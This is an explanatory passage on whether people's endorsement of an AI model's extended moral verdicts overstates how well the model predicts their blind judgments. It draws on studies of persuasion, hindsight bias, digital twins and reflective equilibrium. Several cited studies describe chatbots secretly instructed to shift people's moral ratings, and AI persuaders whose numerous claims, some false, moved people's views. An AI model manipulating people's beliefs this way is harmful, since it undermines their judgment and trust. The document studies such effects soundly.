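The size of the effect is less certain than it looks. Venerina and colleagues say they measured the distance from "predicted" answers taken from the control group. They interpret a smaller distance as more conformity, but people who resisted the AI should have stayed closer to the control group. Either the description or the interpretation seems to be wrong.

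If the result holds, the choice of verdicts may explain why it differs from that of Krügel and colleagues. Both answers to the footbridge dilemma have respectable defenders, so people may accept either one without argument. Venerina and colleagues chose answers that would seem wrong, and some participants who heard no reasons told interviewers that the AI needed more training. Reasons may matter most when people would otherwise dismiss the verdict as a mistake. If so, reasons would have the most influence in an endorsement test when the model has failed to predict the judge's own view.

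The quality of the arguments may also matter. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues described ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep, and models have improved since. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 187 people, including scholars and clergy, compared advice from GPT-4 with that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist and found the two about equally useful. GPT-4 is now an old model. But quality can't fully explain the conflict between the experiments, since the justifications in the Russian study were only a sentence or two long.

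### How far do arguments move people, and for how long?

An experiment in Japan comes closer to an endorsement test, because participants gave their own judgments first. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about the footbridge dilemma and a variant in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley to kill one person instead of five. Participants then read a ChatGPT argument against whichever judgment they had given. Afterward, 36.9% reversed their judgment on the footbridge dilemma and 32.3% on the switch dilemma.

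These figures resemble a conversion rate, which is the share of cases in which a judge endorses a verdict that differs from her blind judgment. In the earlier example, the model's verdicts differed from Ruth's blind judgments in 7 of 20 cases. If she were as easy to persuade as these participants, she would endorse two or three of those seven verdicts.

However, everyone in the experiment received a counterargument. Some people might have changed their answer merely because the researchers asked again, and others after a bare "I disagree" from ChatGPT.

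Research on political persuasion has better controls. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Most conditions involved a conversation with a language model, but some people only read a 200-word message, which is more like the explanation in an endorsement test. On a 100-point scale, conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than its written message did, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5 imply nearly the same. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect remained.

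A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for longer. Its 6,923 participants talked to newer models or to human persuaders, including champion debaters. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

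In this study, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at telling when their partner was making things up. A long list of reasons might therefore win Ruth's endorsement even if several are false.

The models in both studies had instructions to persuade people, while a model that explains an extended verdict usually has no such instructions. But if researchers ask it to justify the verdict, it will tend to write a one-sided case, much as GPT-4 did in its stories of growing wisdom for the moral graph trial.

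Moral views may move as easily as political ones, at least for a few weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas and, a week later, discussed them with a model that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. The two groups started out alike. After the discussions, the first group leaned more towards following rules, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the second more towards maximising overall welfare, by 0.98. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

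Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that the effect did not fade over a similar period. Their 53 participants rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. Ratings hardly changed for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot.

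The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation, but the acts in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so they are a poor comparison. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that Ruth might not realise an explanation had influenced her.

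Asking Ruth again two weeks later therefore wouldn't rule out persuasion, just as it wouldn't rule out the effects of a false attribution. After most of a year, little of the persuasion's effect might remain, but she could have changed her mind for other reasons by then. Whether she was right to be persuaded is a separate question.

### Do reasons help people reject a bad verdict?

Persuasion would be less of a problem if reasons made people accept good verdicts and reject bad ones. Moral questions have no answer key, so the best evidence comes from tasks that do. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Three of the five groups, with 25 people in each, saw the following:

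| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer with an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, and the 4-point rise could easily be chance in such small groups. These results are more favorable to one-sided arguments than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that such arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Still, only arguments both for and against an answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this comparison.

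In another experiment, explanations made people more compliant without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people saw an AI's predictions and then made judgments such as whether a student had passed a course. They followed the AI more often when it added a neutral explanation, but an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Explanations in extremely persuasive language had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

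Explanations worked much better on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only its prediction. They also avoided 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking task in which explanations did not increase reliance on wrong answers. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% always opened both.

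People may be harder to mislead when they can check the reasons. This would explain why explanations did better on logic puzzles and fact-checking than on difficult science problems, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Ruth can check a claim about her own earlier answers, but probably not one about how ibuprofen interacts with blood thinners, so a false medical claim could persuade her.

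Reasons can also make people less likely to agree. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), which predates the current generation of chatbots, people agreed less with a system that recognised activities in videos when its explanations were inaccurate than when it gave none. In *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024), people judged an AI's labels for blurred photographs. Those who were less comfortable with technology, and those more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions, agreed more when the AI gave no explanation.

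These older systems are a poor guide to the size of such effects today, but they show that reasons can lower endorsement as well as raise it. Suppose Ruth's blind judgment is "refer him", and the model reaches the same verdict but explains it by saying that people shouldn't use chatbots late at night. She might find this reason so silly that she rejects the verdict too. The endorsement rate would then understate how well the model had predicted her judgment.

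### Are original judges harder to persuade?

The original judges have already judged related cases, whereas Krügel and colleagues didn't ask their participants for any earlier judgments. The political and moral persuasion studies collected earlier opinions, but on the same issues that people then discussed. None of these studies presented a verdict as an extension of what people had said about other cases.

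Ruth's earlier answers might anchor her. After thinking about three medical questions, she may have her own rule to compare with the verdict, as participants in the first kidney experiment by Chan and colleagues seemed to. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, reports that advice shifted people's choices only temporarily. They often moved back towards their initial preferences when given different advice.

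But her earlier answers could also make her easier to persuade. A model can tell her that "refer him" follows from what she said about the dizzy woman, so rejecting it might make her feel inconsistent. ChatGPT couldn't make this kind of appeal in the footbridge experiment. Either effect could be stronger.

The anchor should weaken as new cases get further from the source cases. Ruth's answers give her some guidance on another question about prescribed medicines, but almost none on whether a chatbot should help a teenager hide a relationship from her parents. She would probably be less sure of her view there. Tamura and colleagues found that people who were less confident in their first judgment were more open to ChatGPT's counterargument, so a bare verdict should influence judges more in distant cases.

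The effect of reasons is harder to predict. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare an AI's explanation with the one they would have given, and that the explanation influences them less when the two differ more. Their experiment tested how people predict an AI's classification of an image, not whether they agree with it. If the theory also applies to moral reasons, unfamiliar arguments in distant cases might influence judges less, which would partly offset the loss of the anchor.

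If the overall influence on judges does grow with distance from the source cases, endorsement rates will be most misleading for the most distant cases, where the test matters most. A model's verdicts will probably match fewer blind judgments on those cases. But judges would also be easier to persuade, so they might endorse the verdicts at nearly the same rate as on closer cases.

Judges should be harder to persuade when their convictions are stronger. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) cites decades of research in which people changed weakly held attitudes fairly easily but resisted persuasion on beliefs tied to their morals or identity. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports experiments with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions.

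Reversals were slightly more common on the footbridge dilemma than on the switch dilemma, although Tamura and colleagues had also expected more resistance on the footbridge dilemma because most people find the idea of pushing someone to his death upsetting. People's confidence in their answers may matter more than the strength of their feelings. But the result for confidence is also uncertain, because unsure people may change their answers more often even without an argument.

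No published experiment appears to have measured how a verdict's influence on a person varies with how similar the new case is to the cases that person judged earlier. Researchers could measure this by asking judges how confident they are in each blind judgment and having other people rate, in advance, how similar each new case is to the source cases.

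## How far does endorsement exceed blind agreement?

No published study appears to have measured the endorsement gap directly, which would require reporting both blind agreement and an endorsement rate for verdicts extended from the judges' own earlier judgments. The closest substitute is an experiment in which people labelled text with or without first seeing a model's suggestions.

### Labelling with and without suggestions

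In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these excerpts, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five annotators read each excerpt and chose any labels that applied.

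One group worked unaided. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which appeared below the excerpt, below the excerpt with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted in the answer form. All annotators could ignore the suggestions. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also applied:

| Annotators who had to agree on a label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
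|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The figure for unaided annotators resembles blind agreement, and the figure for those who saw suggestions resembles an endorsement rate. With majority labels, the gap between them would be 41 to 47 percentage points. A conversion rate can't be calculated because each annotator worked in only one group, so it is unknown what those who saw suggestions would have chosen without them.

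Schroeder and colleagues also calculated how good GPT-4 would look to a developer who used these labels as the correct answers. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also applied) with recall (the share of people's labels that the model also applied):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1, and a model has to do well on both measures to come close. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions below the excerpt. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations. Llama, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

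Annotators who saw suggestions don't seem to have rushed. They spent longer on each excerpt than the unaided group, though they also had an extra question to answer, and they failed checks of basic understanding about as often. They also felt more confident. But the suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. A majority of unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while a majority of those who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

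This only resembles an endorsement test, because the annotators were identifying themes in what other people had said rather than deciding what a chatbot should do. They had 20 labels to consider and could easily overlook one that applied, so some of the increase may come from suggestions that reminded them of labels they had missed. Ruth is unlikely to overlook an option in this way because she has only two, "answer him" and "refer him".

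GPT-4 also hadn't inferred its suggested labels from anything the annotators had said, so they had no earlier judgments to compare the labels with. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that paid crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts or people with ties to the community. Original judges could also be harder to influence. The 41 to 47 points are therefore a poor estimate of the gap for someone like Ruth, but they are a good reason not to use reviewed answers to measure blind agreement.

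### Answering before seeing the prediction

A digital twin is a model that uses information about a person to predict how they would answer new questions. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built twins of 88 paid survey workers. Each worker gave demographic details and answered about 50 questions on subjects such as immigration, crime and health care. GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions from the same surveys.

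When the GPT-4o twin was more than 75% confident, which was about half the time, the system accepted its answer. Participants later answered these questions themselves before seeing the twin's answers. On a seven-point scale, the twin's answers differed from theirs by an average of 0.97 points, compared with 1.47 points on the questions where it was less confident and 1.22 overall.

Whether an average error of about one point is small depends on how hard the answers were to guess. If people's answers had been spread evenly over the scale, always predicting the midpoint would have given an average error of 1.71. If most people gave similar answers, a fixed guess could have had a much smaller error.

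Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made such comparisons in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back to answer new ones. On a measure where 1 means no error, the twins averaged 0.748, random answers scored 0.629, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. Most of the twins' accuracy therefore had little to do with the individuals. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20.

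The same could happen with Ruth. A model without her three source judgments might still output "refer him", because many people would give that answer. To find out whether her judgments contributed anything, researchers have to compare the model's blind agreement with and without them.

After participants in the survey-worker study had seen the twin's answers, 60.7% said these often matched their own choices and 31.5% said they sometimes did. These impressions had a firmer basis than most endorsements, because participants had already committed to their own answers. But Chan, Di and colleagues didn't ask what participants thought of the twin's answer when it differed from theirs, so the study doesn't provide a conversion rate. Despite their favourable impressions, only 5.7% of participants fully trusted the twin, and 25% didn't trust it at all.

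The order of answering matters because seeing a prediction can change a participant's answer. Suppose a participant would have chosen 4 but first sees that her twin chose 6. If she then chooses 5, the measured error falls from two points to one, though the prediction is no better. Once she has seen the 6, researchers can't recover the answer she would have given without it.

People who answer before seeing the verdict may defend their answer simply because they have given it, and a disagreement can prompt them to think of better reasons for it. One participant interviewed by Venerina and colleagues heard the AI give the opposite answer, reread the question and decided that her own answer was the more moral one. Judges who answer blind first may therefore endorse the verdict less often than judges who see it straight away. If so, the gap between endorsement and blind agreement measured on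 the same judges understates how misleading an endorsement rate would be in a study that collected no blind judgments.

### Methods that use past cases

Researchers can score an extension blind without a new survey by using decisions that people made before the method existed. Chen and Zhang did this for their method of deciding new cases from precedents. They kept some recorded decisions as precedents and tried to reproduce others, so the method's output could not have influenced any recorded decision. In four of the five groups, the method improved on written guidelines by 21 to 33 points. These are therefore gains in blind agreement, though with groups rather than individuals.

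In another version, people picked the precedents from 15 retrieved cases. Decisions that had to follow from these precedents matched the record 16 to 23 points more often than decisions based on written rules, again in four of five groups. The same people also gave their own verdicts after reading the cases, but in those four groups their verdicts were not significantly more accurate than the decisions based on rules.

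In the fifth group, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, people's own verdicts did better than the rules, and the binding precedents didn't clearly help. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's tolerance of ambiguous comments may explain the difference. In the other groups, reading the precedents was not enough to make people decide as their group had. A reviewer's approval of a verdict is therefore a poor substitute for a recorded decision, even if the reviewer has studied the precedents.

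The model could also reach a wrong verdict because of which precedents the program retrieved, even if it understood Ruth's values well. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separately varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases shown to a model that had to decide a borderline case. The facts and the outcomes pushed its decision in opposite directions. For example, Ruth's decision to refer the dizzy woman might make the model more likely to refer the man with back pain. But if the woman's situation seemed much more dangerous than his, the contrast might make the model more willing to answer him.

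The paper also notes that earlier methods, including Chen and Zhang's, treat precedents as correctly decided. That assumption is questionable if the judges would decide some of the same cases differently a week later.

### How often do people agree with themselves?

Some of the best evidence again comes from a study of kidney allocation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 82 people, six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of their details to make the repeats hard to spot.

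People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. They had to confirm every choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental selections can't explain much of the variation. People seem to have meant the different choices they made on different occasions.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar results with 404 people. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on people's answers made more errors for those whose choices were less stable, and these errors grew over time.

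This instability limits how high blind agreement can go. The usual rule of thumb is that nobody can be predicted better than they repeat themselves. It is roughly right, but the true limit can be somewhat higher. Suppose that on some close case Ruth says "refer" nine times out of ten, with her answers varying at random. The chance that two of her answers agree is:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that always predicts "refer" will still match 90% of her answers. This exceeds her self-consistency of 82% because the model always gives her usual answer. A model's agreement with a judge is therefore limited by how often she gives her usual answer, which Boerstler and colleagues measured. On their controversial cases, even a perfect prediction of everyone's usual choice would have missed about one answer in eight.

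The best-known comparison of this kind is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 Americans that the researchers have since updated with newer models. Each participant spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed several surveys. The researchers then gave the model Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers and had it predict that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

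| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's self-consistency. On this measure, the best result with Opus 5.5 is 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The model therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure. An earlier version of the study became known for a relative accuracy of 85%, which also needs to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

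Park, Zou and colleagues also found limits to what the model could extend. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. In games with real money, personal information didn't improve the model's predictions, which were no closer than predicting the average choice. A model that matches Ruth's opinions about chatbots might therefore fail to predict what she would do if she had to answer the man herself.

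In some cases, people may have no settled view to predict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers often train models on answers from people who had no real preference or formed one only when asked. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings.) In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, someone rated the harm of two similar requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

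Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no view but answered anyway, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only a small set of conflicting ratings, and the classification depended on judgments about what kind of content people could have a preference about. Most conflicts over value-laden content were classified as constructed preferences. In those cases, people seemed to be weighing real considerations, but their ratings depended on which ones came to mind.

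If Ruth forms her view of the ibuprofen question while she reads it, her blind judgment is only one of the answers she might have given, so a mismatch with the model's verdict is weaker evidence that the model misunderstood her. Her endorsement may also be unreliable, because a judge without a settled view may be especially willing to accept whichever verdict she sees.

Consistent answers may not mean what researchers think they mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, even if the researchers meant "emotionally supportive."

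### An example with 100 judgments

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of judges gives 100 blind judgments on new cases, each with two possible answers. The model's verdicts match 62 of them. The judges then see all 100 verdicts. They reject 3 of the 62 that matched their own answers, perhaps because they dislike the reasons, and endorse 24 of the 38 that didn't match:

| | Endorsed | Rejected | Total |
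|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the blind judgment | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Verdict differs from the blind judgment | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Blind agreement is 62% and the endorsement rate is 83%, so the endorsement gap is 21 points. Of the 38 judgments that initially differed from the model's verdict, 24 moved towards it, a conversion rate of 63%. Three others moved away from it, for a net gain of 21.

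The bottom row shows only that judges endorsed 83% of the verdicts. On nearly a third of those (24 of 83), the judges had first given the opposite answer.

The conversion rate also determines how well endorsement can distinguish a good method from a bad one. Suppose that, whatever the method, judges accept 63% of the verdicts they had disagreed with and reject about 5% of those they had agreed with, as in the table. A poor method that matched 30 of the 100 blind judgments would have an endorsement rate of about 73%. An excellent one that matched 90 would reach about 92%, which is only 19 points higher despite three times the blind agreement.

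Unstable judgments don't explain most of the model's mismatches in this example. If the judges gave their usual answer 87% of the time, as people did on the controversial kidney cases, 62 matches would mean that the model had identified the usual answer in about 66 cases and been wrong about the other 34.

### What could the 21 points consist of?

Some of the 24 converted judgments could come from unstable answers, since a judge might have changed her mind on being asked again even without seeing a verdict. But random changes alone should have moved about as many judgments away from the model's verdicts as towards them. Only 3 moved away, so random variation would explain roughly 3 of the 24 conversions and none of the gap. Instability could still enlarge the gap indirectly, because judges who are torn between two answers are probably easier to influence.

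Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, can only raise the endorsement rate. If one judge in five said yes to everything, as in the earlier example, those judges would endorse about 8 of the 38 mismatched verdicts. Persuasion by the verdict or its reasons could account for many of the others.

There is also **hindsight bias**, the tendency to believe, once you know an answer, that you would have reached it anyway. The classic study is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In the first experiment, telling people how an event had supposedly turned out made them think that outcome had been more likely, whether or not the report was true. It also changed which details of the event they considered relevant. In the second, people tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated how much they would have known. They were largely unaware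 that the knowledge had affected them.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 people, repeated the second experiment, which is the more relevant one here. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) also found the bias, both when comparing people's own judgments before and after they learned an outcome and when comparing judgments made with and without hindsight. People who answered with hindsight first gave lower estimates once they were told to ignore the outcome, so they could set aside at least some of what they knew.

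These experiments concerned how likely events were, and a moral verdict isn't an outcome that turns out to be true. Still, something similar could easily happen to Ruth. She first said "answer him", but when she reads "refer him", the blood thinner suddenly seems the obvious deciding fact. If she comes to believe she would have said "refer him" all along, she has little reason to reject the verdict. Unlike in the choice-blindness experiments, nobody has to tell her that the verdict is hers.

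Finally, some conversions could reflect **real learning**. Ruth might endorse "refer him" because the explanation helped her understand the case better, and she might give the same answer in later similar cases.

Several of these causes can affect the same judgment. Ruth could learn something true from the explanation, find the rest of it persuasive and also want to be agreeable. The totals can't separate the causes, because the table of 100 judgments would be the same whether every converted judge had learned an important fact or believed a false claim about drug interactions.

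## When does a change of mind count in favour of the extension?

In the example with 100 judgments, judges endorsed 24 of the model's verdicts after first giving the opposite answer. All 24 count as mistakes when measured against the blind judgments. But people are sometimes right to change their minds, and in those cases the model's verdict may have fit a judge's commitments better than her first answer did.

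### The case for trusting the second answer

Suppose Ruth first says that the chatbot should answer the man with back pain, because ibuprofen is an ordinary painkiller and his question reminds her of the one about paracetamol. Then she reads the model's explanation that the chatbot can't check the man's medical history or what else he takes. Ruth had sent the woman with the blood-pressure tablets to a clinician for the same reason. She realises that she overlooked it this time and endorses "refer him".

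It would be odd to hold this against the model. Ruth's first answer was a quick reaction to a case she had never thought about. In her second, she took account of everything she had considered the first time, plus something that already mattered to her. Researchers who reward models only for matching blind judgments will also reward them for reproducing her oversights.

Philosophers call this kind of mutual adjustment **reflective equilibrium**. According to *Reflective equilibrium* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), John Rawls introduced the term but traced the idea to Nelson Goodman's work on inductive logic. Goodman argued that rules of inference are justified by their agreement with the particular inferences people accept, but that people may also give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Rawls applied the idea to ethics. A person starts with judgments about cases,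 looks for principles that would explain them, and revises the judgments or the principles until they agree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that a principle may cover cases on which the person had no view, and that she can then form a new judgment, which may agree or disagree with the principle. Similarly, in an endorsement test, Ruth accepts or rejects the model's account of what her judgments imply for a new case. According to the entry, principles carry no weight in reflective equilibrium until the person is won over to them. On this view, Ruth's considered acceptance matters more than her first reaction.

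Philosophers disagree about how much weight a person's initial judgments deserve. Catherine Elgin presumes in favour of them, since a set of beliefs might fit together only because someone has ignored whatever didn't fit. Michael DePaul lets people abandon them altogether, as they might after converting to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. Ruth would need a reason to drop "answer him" on Elgin's view, while DePaul would give that answer no special standing.

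Rawls wanted only judgments from people who are reasonably well informed, calm enough to think, and have nothing to gain from the result. This may exclude hasty blind judgments as well as endorsements from judges who want to please the researchers. The fuller version of his method, wide reflective equilibrium, also requires people to consider many principles and the arguments for and against each, whereas an endorsement test usually shows judges one verdict and the reasons in its favour. Reflective equilibrium therefore supports letting judges reconsider, but gives little support for relying on their answers when they have heard only one side.

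### What makes a new view better than the old one?

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people can often show that one moral view improves on another even if they can't prove either from first principles. If someone can convincingly describe the move from one view to a second as a gain in understanding, and nobody can do the same for the reverse move, the second view is better.

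Taylor takes an example from physics. Followers of Aristotle thought that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's approach explained both the motion and why the Aristotelians had found it puzzling. A physicist could gain understanding by moving from Aristotle's view to Galileo's, but not by moving in the other direction.

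In everyday life, people can sometimes recognise a gain more directly because they can see which error they have corrected. They may have cleared up a confusion, removed a contradiction or noticed a relevant factor they had ignored. Taylor describes a boy, Pete, who screams at his parents and treats his younger siblings with contempt. He eventually realises that he had been assuming, without quite thinking it, that his family owed him more because he was the eldest. Once he sees the assumption clearly, he rejects it. His earlier judgments about his family were sincere, and a model could have scored well on blind agreement by predicting them.

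Ruth's revision fits this pattern, since she had ignored a factor that she agrees is relevant. If she returned to "answer him" by ignoring that factor again, nobody would call it a gain in understanding. But she could also return to it because she had found a further consideration. Taylor allows for this, because he claims only that the new view is better than the old one, not that it is final.

In other cases, a judge has to weigh conflicting values. Ruth cares about getting people help quickly and about being careful with prescribed medicines, and these conflict in the ibuprofen question. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, argues that a more comprehensive value, which often has no name, includes both considerations as parts and determines how much each one counts. For example, a committee can weigh one philosopher's originality against another's sensitivity to history because both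 contribute to philosophical talent.

For Ruth, the comprehensive value might be something like getting the man safely through the night. A nurse on an all-night phone line could do that better than a quick chatbot answer. If the model's explanation helps her see this, she can change her answer without giving up either value. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* criticises Chang's argument that rational choice always depends on such values. But the argument for endorsement requires only the weaker claim that people sometimes resolve conflicts this way.

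### Can people check the moral reasoning of a wiser system?

Klingefjord and colleagues based their definition of a wiser value on the work of both philosophers. In their trial, participants endorsed values that others had ranked as wiser than their own. The researchers drew the ambitious conclusion that people can evaluate moral reasoning by a system more capable than themselves. They hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and links to a moral graph, and that people could check the additions.

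The argument depends on four premises:

1. Participants endorsed the ranking of other values above their own.
2. Those values really were wiser.
3. Participants endorsed the ranking because they could tell that the values were wiser, and would have rejected a ranking that was wrong.
4. People who can do this with one another's values can also do it with those of a much more capable system.

The first premise is uncertain because the 89% may mean only that participants found their own value's position fair. The second premise depends on the votes of other participants, and GPT-4's stories may have influenced those votes.

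Persuasion could undermine the third premise. To check reasoning, people have to reject bad arguments as well as accept good ones, but the trial measured approval only of rankings that had already won a vote. If participants would also have approved 80% of the same rankings when reversed, their 89% approval would be very weak evidence of which values were wiser. This is a serious possibility, because in experiments with the footbridge dilemma, advice in either direction persuaded most people.

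There is some evidence on the other side. Participants could answer that the person in a story had not become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants saw no wiser choice between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which seemed to be separate goods. If participants had rejected a persuasive story about someone moving from one to the other, that would support the third premise. But the program wrote stories only about values that a model had grouped as plausibly more or less wise versions of each other, so participants may never have seen one about this pair.

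The fourth premise is the hardest to assess because a more capable system might be more persuasive as well as better at moral reasoning. People's endorsement would then be more deserved, but the system's persuasiveness would make it less informative.

One defence of the premise is that people can often follow a mathematical proof they could never have found. The comparison works fairly well for moral arguments that expose a contradiction or an overlooked fact, because people can check those themselves. It works much less well for deciding whether a fictional parent who discovers curiosity has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems could help with the checking and that people could check those systems. But someone at each stage would still have to be able to reject a bad argument.

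The trial therefore doesn't establish their conclusion, though the conclusion may still be partly true, especially for reasoning that people can break into small steps and check.

### What if the opposite verdict would also have won her over?

Economists and lawyers have argued about a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without taking options away. For example, an employer might enroll employees in a pension plan automatically but let them leave. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) defends this standard in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* but acknowledges that it doesn't always give a single answer.

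In one example, Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, emphasising how much he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation, emphasising how much he could lose by having it, and Thomas agrees again. He is content with the decision in both worlds, so his approval can't show which advice was better.

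The same could be true of Ruth. If she would also have endorsed "answer him" after reading an equally good explanation for it, her endorsement of "refer him" is no reason to prefer that verdict. A developer could adopt either policy and truthfully report that the original judge approved.

Sunstein replies that the standard still rules some options out. If an employer puts salads at the front of the cafeteria and a customer dislikes the salad she picks, the nudge has failed by her own standards. Similarly, Ruth would surely reject a verdict that the chatbot should tell the man to take twice the usual dose. But the standard is easy to meet, and both "answer" and "refer" could meet it.

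Sunstein suggests choosing among the remaining options by looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. Evidence about welfare could show which decision was better for Thomas. But it wouldn't show which verdict is closer to what Ruth believes, because the safer verdict may not be. Sunstein's second suggestion is more useful here, since it resembles asking Ruth for a blind judgment after giving her balanced information about the case.

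In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) argues that Thomas's approval is less settled than it looks. Shortly before the operation, he might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on how someone presents the choice to him, so it can't determine how they ought to present it.

Sugden also denies that people have hidden, consistent preferences that their mistakes distort. If he is right, there may be no fact about what Ruth "really" thinks of a close case. Researchers should then record that she has no settled view, rather than treat either answer as her true view.

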